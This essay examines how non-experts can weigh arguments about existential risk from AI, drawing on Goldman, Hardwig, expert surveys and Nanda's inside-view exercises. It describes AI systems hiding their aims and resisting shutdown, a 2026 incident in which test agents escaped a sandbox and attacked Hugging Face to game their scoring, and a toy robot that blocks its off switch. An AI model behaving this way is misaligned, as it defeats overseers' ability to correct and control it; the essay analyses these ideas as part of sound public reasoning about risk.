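# Tools that help non-experts judge AI alignment arguments for themselves

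## Judging the argument or choosing the expert

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. Some AI researchers think that failing at it could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Others with similar credentials think the danger is remote or imaginary, and anyone who looks up the question soon finds both views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) begins with two estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe: 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not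 an unreasonable estimate". He also told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

A non-expert here means someone without research training in alignment, whatever else they know. Non-experts can either defer to someone else or weigh the reasons for a view themselves. To defer is to adopt a view because another person holds it, without weighing that person's reasons. Exercises, explainers, adjustable models, chatbots and courses now exist that help people weigh reasons, or could. They are useful to the extent that they make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A tool that only changes people's opinions can easily be mistaken for one that improves their judgment, because people may leave either one with new views.

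### The argument in dispute

The case for worry has many versions. Most of them share six steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and they will probably succeed.
2. They will give many of these systems goals to pursue over long periods with little supervision, because such systems are worth more to customers than ones that wait for instructions.
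3. Training shapes a system's behaviour, but it does not let anyone write the system's goals in directly or read them off afterwards, so some systems will end up with goals that nobody intended.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and avoids correction, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to do these things.
5. A system more capable than its overseers could hide what it was after, and could then defeat any attempt to switch it off.
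6. People would lose control of their future for good, and might all die.

Alignment researchers call the tendency in step 4 *instrumental convergence*. None of the steps requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, a point central to the analysis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The objection that computers have no feelings therefore does not weaken the argument.

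Other objections weaken the argument more. Some researchers deny that present methods lead to such systems, in which case the danger would come from a technology that nobody has. Some expect AI systems to remain tools, with no aims beyond the task in hand. Others accept that AI systems will have such aims but doubt that these would lead to a drive for self-preservation, or think that people would notice trouble early and turn the system off. People who accept all six steps still disagree about how likely the conclusion is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat it as close to certain if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who thinks each step is likely but not certain will get a much lower probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

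In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, an incident both sides can cite. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that investigators found about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test would score them and to get round it. That looks like step 4 on a small scale, since the agents did something nobody wanted because it served the task. It is weaker evidence for steps 5 and 6, because people discovered and investigated the attack, and trying to get round a test is very different from trying to gain power. A non-expert can follow all of this and still not know how much weight to give the incident.

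### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), described this predicament and named it the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other in front of a novice. The novice has no opinions in their field, or none that he trusts enough to use as a yardstick, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. A scientist who sizes up a colleague can compare the colleague's claims with her own beliefs, and the novice cannot. Goldman asked whether he can nevertheless have good reason to give one of the two more credence. His answer was a qualified yes, and he listed five sources from which the reason might come:

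- (A) the arguments that the two experts offer for their own views and against each other's;
- (B) the agreement of further experts with one side or the other;
- (C) appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, including the appraisals implicit in degrees and other credentials;
- (D) evidence of interests and biases;
- (E) track records.

Sources B to E give expert-choice heuristics, which are rules for deciding whom to trust by outward signs. Source A is different because a novice can use arguments in two ways. In *direct* argumentative justification, he gains good reason to believe the conclusion by gaining good reason to believe the premises and to think they support it. In *indirect* argumentative justification, he watches how the experts argue and infers which of them knows more. For example, one expert may offer a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other brings, while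 the other never offers one in return. Even if the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, he may take this pattern as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows the subject better.

Goldman thought direct justification was hard to get because much of an expert's argument consists of what he called esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. In a footnote he divided these into statements a novice cannot understand and statements a novice understands but cannot assess. The alignment argument consists almost entirely of the second kind. Its six steps contain no technical vocabulary, and anyone can understand the sentence "some systems will end up with goals that nobody intended", but a novice cannot assess whether it is true of systems that do not exist yet. This makes the subject feel easier than it is, and an explainer can make the argument completely clear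 without helping the reader judge it.

Indirect justification has its own weakness in this field. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies may come from practice at debating, and much of the public argument over AI happens in interviews, podcasts and posts, where polish matters a lot. A sceptic who finds the topic silly may also not bother to prepare rebuttals, and would then look outmatched for a reason unrelated to knowledge.

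### Counting heads

If the arguments are too hard to weigh, a reader might go with the majority. The AI Impacts project has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also gives the wording. AI Impacts collected the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. For that round, the Hungarian site Portfolio reported a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the survey team pooled three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%.

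Opinion across the field changed less than the doubled median suggests. The rest of the distribution moved less, and the mean rose by about two percentage points. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already given at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). People like to answer in round numbers, so when close to half of them say 10% or more, a small shift is enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The spread of answers is steadier, with roughly half of these researchers putting the risk below 10% and a quarter putting it at 25% or higher.

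These figures come from researchers who had published at one of six leading venues for AI research in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard back from about a tenth, and analysed 1,580 responses. The survey team thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Respondents split almost evenly over what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In an even more recent but smaller and less careful poll, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026 whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not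 plausible at all, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

Individual estimates vary even more, and they often answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. *Will AI End Humanity?*, from NDTV, reports that more than 270 experts questioned for the MIT AI Risk Initiative put a 10% chance on an event causing over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. The 10% in the AI Impacts survey, in Hubinger's post and in the MIT figure refers to a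 different event each time, so the matching numbers do not show a consensus.

Even where the question is the same, Goldman doubted that a larger number of believers automatically makes a claim more credible, and he gave the doubt a mathematical form. Let H be a claim and X an expert who believes it. How far X's belief should move a listener depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

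When a second expert, Y, agrees, the listener multiplies by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X believes it and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X believes it and H is false)

If Y is as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, this second ratio equals one and Y's agreement adds no further evidence about H. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement is just as uninformative if Y adopts X's view only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

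In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. The listener then learns that an expert believes the claim. If that expert would believe it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false, the odds double, and the listener moves to about 18%. A second, equally good expert who reached the same view independently would double the odds again, to about 31%. But if fifty colleagues just repeat the first expert's opinion, whether or not the claim is true, the listener should stay at 18%. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that the non-independence principle holds in general and thinks Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. On either view, readers of AI surveys still have a practical problem, because nobody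 outside the field can see who took their opinion from whom.

There is reason to suspect that many respondents borrow their estimates from other people. The AI Impacts *FAQ* addresses the concern that worried researchers were especially likely to take the survey and so inflated the result. It replies that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median in 2023 as everyone else. That is a good reply, but it also means that a good number of respondents had done little thinking of their own on the question, which is a problem for anyone relying on how many experts agree. The same problem is easier to see with chatbots. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on 241 language models from 33 developers that answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers should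 hardly count as 241 separate judgements, because developers presumably train such models on overlapping text, some of which may well discuss these very surveys. Someone who gets an answer of "about 10%" from each of three chatbots has therefore learned little more than they did from the first.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which leading researchers and company heads signed in 2023, gives the reader agreement but no argument. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement shows that serious people are worried about the risk, which refutes the claim that no one in the field is, but a reader who wants to know whether the signatories are right has to look elsewhere.

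### Who counts as an expert

Credentials, which fall under source C, are supposed to separate people who know a subject from people who only have opinions about it. They work well in fields that have settled what their members must know. Alignment is a young field, and it is unclear which credential is relevant. A Turing Award certifies achievement in computing, but whether a future AI system would resist correction is only partly a question about machine learning. It also depends on how goal-directed agents behave, what companies do under competition and how institutions fail.

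The credential a non-expert looks for also partly determines the answer they get. Alignment specialists have read the most about the subject, but many presumably entered the field because they were already worried. Staff at the leading laboratories see the newest systems first, but they are paid by the companies that build them. Academics are more independent of those companies but further from the newest systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

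In an earlier survey, Severin Field looked more closely at what AI experts know about the argument they are so often asked to judge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Respondents rated how familiar they were with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements drawn from common objections. They then read a short text and rated the statements again.

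Familiarity with the safety concepts was low. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%, and for instrumental convergence, the idea in step 4, it was 63%. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Four of the nine statements match the disputed parts of the standard argument:

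| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers (mean, 1–5) | Academics (mean, 1–5) | Industry (mean, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI (defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
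| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers and the other respondents disagree most about whether the off switch will work and least about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. The off-switch question looks like a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger one, so it could be a useful one for a non-expert to concentrate on. But the safety researchers' figures come from ten people at most, and everyone answered before the systems of 2026 existed, which matters especially for the opinions about existing methods.

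Field also found that the less familiar respondents were less concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn the systems off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having met the ideas rather than rejecting them. The data give this modest support. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about a subject read about it. And the survey measured whether people recognised terms, which is a poor guide to whether they had met the ideas. Half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most did not know the name for the idea.

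Each respondent in the reading experiment was randomly assigned one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on fears about alignment, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a vivid near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *WIRED* article on blocking the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts did not differ reliably in their effects. Field reads this as a sign of settled worldviews. The small sample could equally explain it, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a study of that size would miss anything short of a large effect. The experiment also did not test whether readers had understood the passage or could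 tell its stronger claims from its weaker ones, so an expert who read carefully, found a flaw and kept her opinion counts the same as one who skimmed.

A non-expert who defers to "AI researchers" is therefore deferring in part to people who have not examined the argument. Deferring only to those who have examined it brings back the worry about who chooses to enter the field. Some philosophers conclude that non-experts should defer anyway, because they would do even worse judging for themselves.

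### Interests and track records

Source D is often the easiest for a novice to use. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of papers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. A novice with nothing else to go on may reasonably prefer an expert who has no stake in the answer to one who does.

People on every side of the dispute over AI have interests that could bias them. Warnings from AI companies may advertise how powerful their products are, and their reassurances may ward off regulation. Alignment researchers depend on funders who think the problem is important, and critics may have built their careers on a rival approach to AI. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former AI laboratory employees. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind,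 invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, SMARTmania reported. A warning carries more weight when someone resigns to give it. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that the companies were gambling with people's lives, which is evidence that he meant it. But sincere people are often wrong, and Goldman's own point was that interests and biases can distort a person's judgement even when that person isn't lying.

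Goldman thought source E, the track record, might be the novice's best evidence, and he explained how a novice can check one. In 2001 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. A statement about the eclipse was esoteric in 2001 and will then become what Goldman called exoteric, meaning that anyone can check it. A person who makes many such statements and is repeatedly right has shown that she knows something.

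Parts of the AI debate do become exoteric in this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI systems would be able, among other things, to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to fine-tune a language model on their own. Anyone will be able to check whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute collects precise forecasts from experts, practised forecasters and the public so that it can score them as the dates pass, as Insider.gr reported in its Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Its experts disagree widely even on questions of this kind, so some will score much better than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems,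 a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

Researchers as a group have so far tended to move their forecasts earlier. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts respondents who were asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people named 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Judged by the later forecasts, the earlier groups underestimated the pace of progress. A novice therefore has reason to discount confident claims that such AI is a lifetime away. The revisions are less useful for judging claims about alignment, because a person can foresee how capable a system will be and still misjudge whether people can control it.

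### Measuring whether a tool helps

Each of these signs fails in some situations, which is a reason to help non-experts judge the arguments themselves. In Goldman's terms, a tool that does this tries to make particular esoteric statements accessible to the reader. Five measures help show whether such a tool works, and studies that report only one or two of them are easy to misread.

*Comprehension* is whether a reader can correctly state what an argument claims and how its steps connect. *Belief shift* is the change in a person's stated probability or agreement after using the tool. *Discrimination* is how much more readily a person accepts true claims or sound arguments than false or unsound ones. *Calibration* is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. *Retention* is how much of any gain remains after weeks or months.

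An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Two groups each read a different explainer about AI and then judge twenty claims, ten true and ten false. Readers of the first explainer accept 8 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones. Readers of the second accept 9 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones. A researcher who tested only true claims would prefer the second explainer, but its readers have mostly learned to accept claims whether or not they are true. They accept true claims only 10 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 50 points for the first group, and they judge 11 of the twenty claims correctly, compared with 15. If everyone in both groups reports being 90% sure of each verdict, the first group is overconfident by 15 points and the second by 35. Both groups might also have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by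 the same amount, so a study that measured only belief shift would find no difference between the explainers.

The example works because someone knows which of the twenty claims are true, but nobody knows whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is the claim that matters most. There may be no one left to check the answer if the catastrophe happens, and its absence by a given date is only weak evidence of whose estimate was better. Suppose someone is evenly split between a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and another who gives zero. If 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, that person should still put 47% on the first forecaster, because both forecasters expected that outcome. A change in a reader's estimate of the risk is therefore never, by itself, evidence that a tool has taught them anything.

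Researchers have to use substitutes. One is a control argument, a deliberately irrelevant argument that some respondents see in place of the real one. At least one poll on AI risk has used this method. If the control shifts beliefs nearly as much as the real argument, most of the shift came from being asked twice, wanting to please the pollster or seeing the subject mentioned. If the real argument shifts beliefs much more, its content caused the difference. The argument could still be wrong, because a persuasive but false argument would pass the same test.

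Testers can try a tool on old forecasts whose outcomes are now known. They can show people arguments from some years ago about what AI would be able to do by now and see whether the tool helps people favour the ones whose predictions came true. Testers have to exclude anyone who remembers the outcome, and the test suits arguments about capabilities, which can be checked within a few years, better than arguments about control.

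Technical claims with known answers are the easiest to collect. For example, "Developers write a language model's goals into its code by hand" is false, and "AI agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company" is true. Such claims can be used to measure discrimination, calibration and, if readers are tested again some weeks later, retention. But they test each piece of the argument separately, so a reader could judge every piece correctly and still be unable to say whether the pieces together make the off switch likely to fail.

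## Exercises for forming one's own view, and the case for deferring instead

Written exercises are among the simplest tools for putting the pieces of an argument together, since they need only a timer and a blank page. *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (2022), by Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, gives four exercises for people who already know something about alignment. Alignment researchers use *inside view* to mean a view based on a person's own model of how things work rather than on trust in someone else. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for an intuitive guess made without looking up how often similar things have happened.) The slides for a workshop on the same method, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, allow five minutes for writing an argument down and fifteen for improving it.

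### Four exercises on one premise

The first exercise is to take a large claim and spend at least five minutes breaking it into smaller claims that would together support it. Nanda calls this zooming in. His example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He breaks it into four premises:

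1. AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
2. If it does, it will by default be likely to want to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. If it wants to, it will probably succeed.
4. People can do something today that makes the catastrophe less likely.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, and none has to be certain. The second is hard to judge as worded, because so much depends on what "want" means.

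The next exercise is to pick one premise and break it down in the same way. Someone who does this with the second premise might write:

- (a) Companies will build AGI systems that pursue goals over long periods, and not only systems that answer questions.
- (b) Training will leave some of these systems with goals that nobody intended.
- (c) Most such goals are easier to reach if people cannot interfere, so the system will have a reason to take control away from them.
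- (d) Developers will not find and fix the problem before they release the system.

The first three are steps 2 to 4 of the standard argument, and none of the four depends on the word "want". Breaking down (b) again might produce the claim that several different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training and to different behaviour only in new situations. Eventually the reader reaches a question she cannot break down any further, such as how often this happens in practice. Nanda advises marking it as a black box and not pretending to understand it.

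The third exercise is to spend five minutes listing as many counter-arguments to a premise as possible, good or bad, and then discard the weak ones. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* gives four against the second premise: nobody has an economic incentive to create a dangerous system, there will be warning shots, alignment will be easy, and AGI will not be an agent. It helps to ask which of the smaller claims each objection denies. If AGI is not an agent, (a) is false, and if alignment is easy, (b) or (d) is false. The incentives objection is weaker than it looks, because a company with an incentive to build a useful system could still build a dangerous one by mistake. Warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that alert people in time, count only against (d). The attack on Hugging Face could be a warning shot, but whether it supports the objection depends on what AI companies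 do differently because of it.

The last exercise is to read something and summarise it. Nanda leaves the choice of text open, but a reader who has just built the case for worry will probably learn most from a text that rejects it, such as an essay arguing that AI systems will remain tools. The reader takes rough notes, then spends at least five minutes cutting them down to a few points, including any assumptions the essay does not state. The summary might read: "Customers want control over what they buy, so companies will keep selling systems that wait for instructions. The essay assumes, without saying so, that a system that waits is worth about as much as one that doesn't." This assumption is a crux between the essay and claim (a), and it is much easier to investigate than whether AI is dangerous.

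She should not argue back while she summarises. If a step looks doubtful, she writes it down as an assumption and carries on, because it is very hard to understand a view and evaluate it at the same time. When she evaluates it, she should find at least one point of agreement before she objects. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda also recommends summarising a person's view back to them, since correcting a summary is easier than teaching the view from the beginning.

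The longer exercise in that earlier post is to set a timer for an hour and write out the case for AI safety as the most important problem to work on. The person doing it then goes back over whatever seems confusing or weak, lists counter-arguments and repeats the process. The exercise starts with one side, and someone who spends an hour building a case may grow attached to it. The sample questions in the later post are more even-handed, since most come in two versions, such as whether the world could or couldn't coordinate to not build AGI.

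### Do the exercises work?

No controlled test of these exercises seems to exist. The posts and the slides report none, and the evidence for the exercises is Nanda's experience and some appreciative comments. A trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could have half of a group do the exercises while the other half spends the same time reading about the same premise, then ask everyone to find the flaws in unfamiliar arguments.

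In a comment on Nanda's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah strongly recommended the exercises but doubted that zooming in was a good way to build a view from scratch. The hard part is choosing the right smaller claims. Beginners will do this badly at first, and even experienced people break the same claim down differently. Claims (a) to (d) are themselves a flawed choice because they leave out the possibility that a system might hide its aims from its testers. That possibility is step 5 of the standard argument and a large part of why (d) might be true. A person could do all four exercises carefully and never notice the omission. Starting from a specialist's published list of premises would make this less likely, but the reader would then be deferring to the specialist about which questions matter.

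Shah also suggested testing whether someone understands the argument by asking them to describe an experiment that would show a goal-directed agent pursuing an instrumental goal, in enough detail that a programmer could build it today. For claim (c), the experiment might use a simulated robot that earns points by collecting coins. Halfway through each run, a switch turns the robot off unless it has pushed a block in front of the switch. Pushing the block earns no points. In a second version, the switch does nothing. If the robot learns to push the block only in the first version, it is preventing the shutdown as a means to getting coins.

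This exercise is demanding for someone who has never programmed, but it is difficult to bluff because a programmer can tell whether anything is missing from the description. It tests only comprehension. People who disagree completely about whether AGI would resist shutdown could write the same description, since a toy robot that blocks a switch shows only that the mechanism is possible.

### Following one claim to the bottom

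Twenty minutes of writing can organise what a person already believes, but it adds few facts. Holden Karnofsky's *Minimal-trust investigations* describes the other extreme, in which the investigator stops relying on other people's judgement about one narrow question and studies the evidence until she can keep up with experts on it. His main example is an investigation from the early years of GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good with each dollar. It examined the claim that mosquito nets treated with long-lasting insecticide are a cheap and effective way to prevent malaria.

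The usual case for the nets relies on a Cochrane review, a rigorous summary of the trials, which estimated that they save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials. He found that researchers in some trials visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using their nets, which charities do not do. None of the trials tested long-lasting nets. The most recent trial ended in 2001, and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

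GiveWell therefore had to find out whether the nets still worked. Its staff collected scattered figures on how many people used them, read manufacturers' product descriptions, watched charities hand out nets and asked the charities for their own data. Some people told the staff that malaria fell wherever nets arrived. When the staff looked into this, they found that at least some of the supposed data were estimates that already assumed nets reduce malaria.

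Karnofsky ended with nearly the same view he had started with. He was more worried about resistance, and he thought people probably used their nets as intended 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as in the original trials. The work went on for years and, by his later estimate, took at least dozens of hours and perhaps hundreds. He counts it among the investigations he learned least from, because the conventional view held up so well, whereas most of GiveWell's investigations left much more doubt.

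He mentions AI only as a subject he would like to investigate, by reproducing an important experimental result himself. Nobody could investigate the second premise the way he investigated the nets, because there are no trials of AGI to read. A determined reader could still trace claim (b) to experiments on present systems and check how researchers ran them.

Two of his less time-consuming habits are more useful here. When one person criticises another for saying something, he looks up what the other person said and reads it in context. This can take less than an hour, and he is surprised how often the criticism misdescribes the original. He also picks a small part of a subject, studies it thoroughly, sees who reasons well about it and then trusts those people on the rest. Goldman's novice could do this too, and would then have some evidence about the experts that he had checked himself. This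 method can fail because an outsider may misunderstand the small part, and an expert on the subject may never have looked closely at that part.

### Nanda's doubts about his own method

Karnofsky says 99% of what he believes is based on some form of trust. Nanda is also wary of telling people to think for themselves. He thinks people often wildly overrate inside views, which feel true much more often than they are. He suggests listing five respected alignment researchers and either taking a majority vote among them on every question or choosing one at random and adopting that person's beliefs. He doesn't consider either rule very good, but he predicts this kind of deference would be right more often than the vast majority of inside views. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it doesn't specify who goes on the list, which partly determines the answer.

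As a student, Nanda believed that before he graduated he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was most useful. This pressure made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field. When Shah asked him what fraction of people trying to form inside views run into problems like these, he guessed about 40%. He now tells people that they do not have to form an inside view, and that anyone who finds the attempt very stressful should stop.

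Shah thinks the main reason to form your own view is that it leads to better research. He imagines a newcomer, Bob, who asks an expert, Alice, what to work on, and she names a topic. If Bob had to bet on which of them was right about the topic's importance, he should bet on Alice. But Bob doesn't understand how work on her topic would reduce the danger, so he might have a 1% chance of making useful progress on it, compared with 50% on a topic whose purpose he does understand, and he should work on the second. This is a good argument for researchers, but it doesn't help a voter or a parent who only wants to know whether the danger is real. Like Bob when he has to bet, they need to judge who is more likely to be right.

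### The argument for deferring

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that in most cases such a person should not make up her own mind at all. His argument concerns a layperson and an expert who has reached some conclusion after long inquiry:

1. The layperson can have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons for the conclusion. This makes it rational for her to believe it too, even though she has none of the evidence herself.
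2. She has not done the inquiry. She may lack the training to do it, to assess the expert's evidence or even to understand it.
3. Where a question needs sustained inquiry, and such inquiry works, the person who has done it is less likely to be wrong.
4. Only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is a good one. The layperson may raise objections, but she has to let the expert dispose of them, even if they still seem good to her.
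5. So where there is expert opinion on a question, she should defer to it.

Hardwig allows a layperson not to defer when she has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, but not because she has read up on the subject. He writes in a footnote that a patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading a little about his illness. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors and says that many scientists who contribute to such papers do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

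The third premise is the doubtful one when the subject is alignment. Doctors learn from long practice partly because they see which patients recover, but nobody has yet been able to learn how AGI behaves by seeing results. Nanda similarly advises people to ask whether experts would find out if their views were wrong. He thinks mathematicians usually would and moral philosophers often would not. Hardwig also grants that laypeople have no way to choose when even the best experts disagree. He says they should then suspend belief or, if they cannot, accept that they have no rational basis for what they believe.

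In the spring of 2020, eminent scientists disagreed about whether governments should impose lockdowns, and people had to act anyway. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (Levy and Savulescu, 2020) considers three ways for non-experts to respond: weighing the experts' arguments, splitting the difference between them, or working out which expert is more reliable. Levy and Savulescu liked none of these but thought weighing the arguments was the worst, because lay people usually have only a broad grasp of the science and overestimate their understanding. Splitting the difference can be worse than siding with either expert. For example, half a dose of antibiotics may do more harm than a full dose or none. Looking for the more reliable expert exposes cranks, but it does not help when both sides have excellent credentials, as Neil Ferguson and John Ioannidis did in the lockdown dispute.

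Even so, Levy and Savulescu do not think people should always defer. They think non-experts should defer to settled science, which people from many fields have tested over many years. A consensus that forms within months may come from groupthink, and while a question is unsettled, people with other relevant knowledge have a duty to challenge the answers. By this standard, an economist could reasonably dispute step 2 of the alignment argument, which is about what companies will build and sell, while deferring to specialists on what training does to a model. Readers without relevant expertise do not have this duty, so the argument gives them less encouragement.

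### How well people know what they understand

The claim that people think they understand more than they do comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

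Regular use of AI products might strengthen the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and daily chatbot users could easily make this mistake about language models. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also feel that they know whatever they could quickly ask an AI.

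Writing an argument down as premises resembles the explaining stage of Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, so it may well make people less sure that they understand the argument. That doubt may not be specific to the argument, however. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper thought they knew less about how snow forms. So a reader who feels less sure of claim (b) after writing it out may simply feel less sure of everything, and has not necessarily found anything wrong with (b).

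There is even less reason to expect that explaining will moderate people's opinions. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain how a policy would work became less extreme in their views about it. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists two attempts to reproduce the finding, published in 2021 and 2023, and records both as failures. Other experimenters reproduced the effect, but only for issues that people judge by their consequences, not for those involving values they consider non-negotiable.

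These findings don't show that lay people should leave the argument to experts. Researchers have found the illusion in experts too, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may also affect scientific thinking. The experiments also did not compare people who judged an argument with people who chose an expert, and people may be just as overconfident about their ability to choose an expert.

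### What deference cannot do

Deferring requires judgement about whom to defer to. Someone who goes by the average on a forecasting site gives most weight to past accuracy, while someone who listens to the heads of AI laboratories gives most weight to inside information. In 2026 one newcomer to the field described being unable to rank several forecasters who all knew far more about AI. The newcomer half seriously considered assigning each of them a face of a die and planning a career around the roll, but even that would have required choosing which forecasters to include. The newcomer eventually decided that thinking about whom to trust had become a way of avoiding the subject, and that it was better to learn about AI itself.

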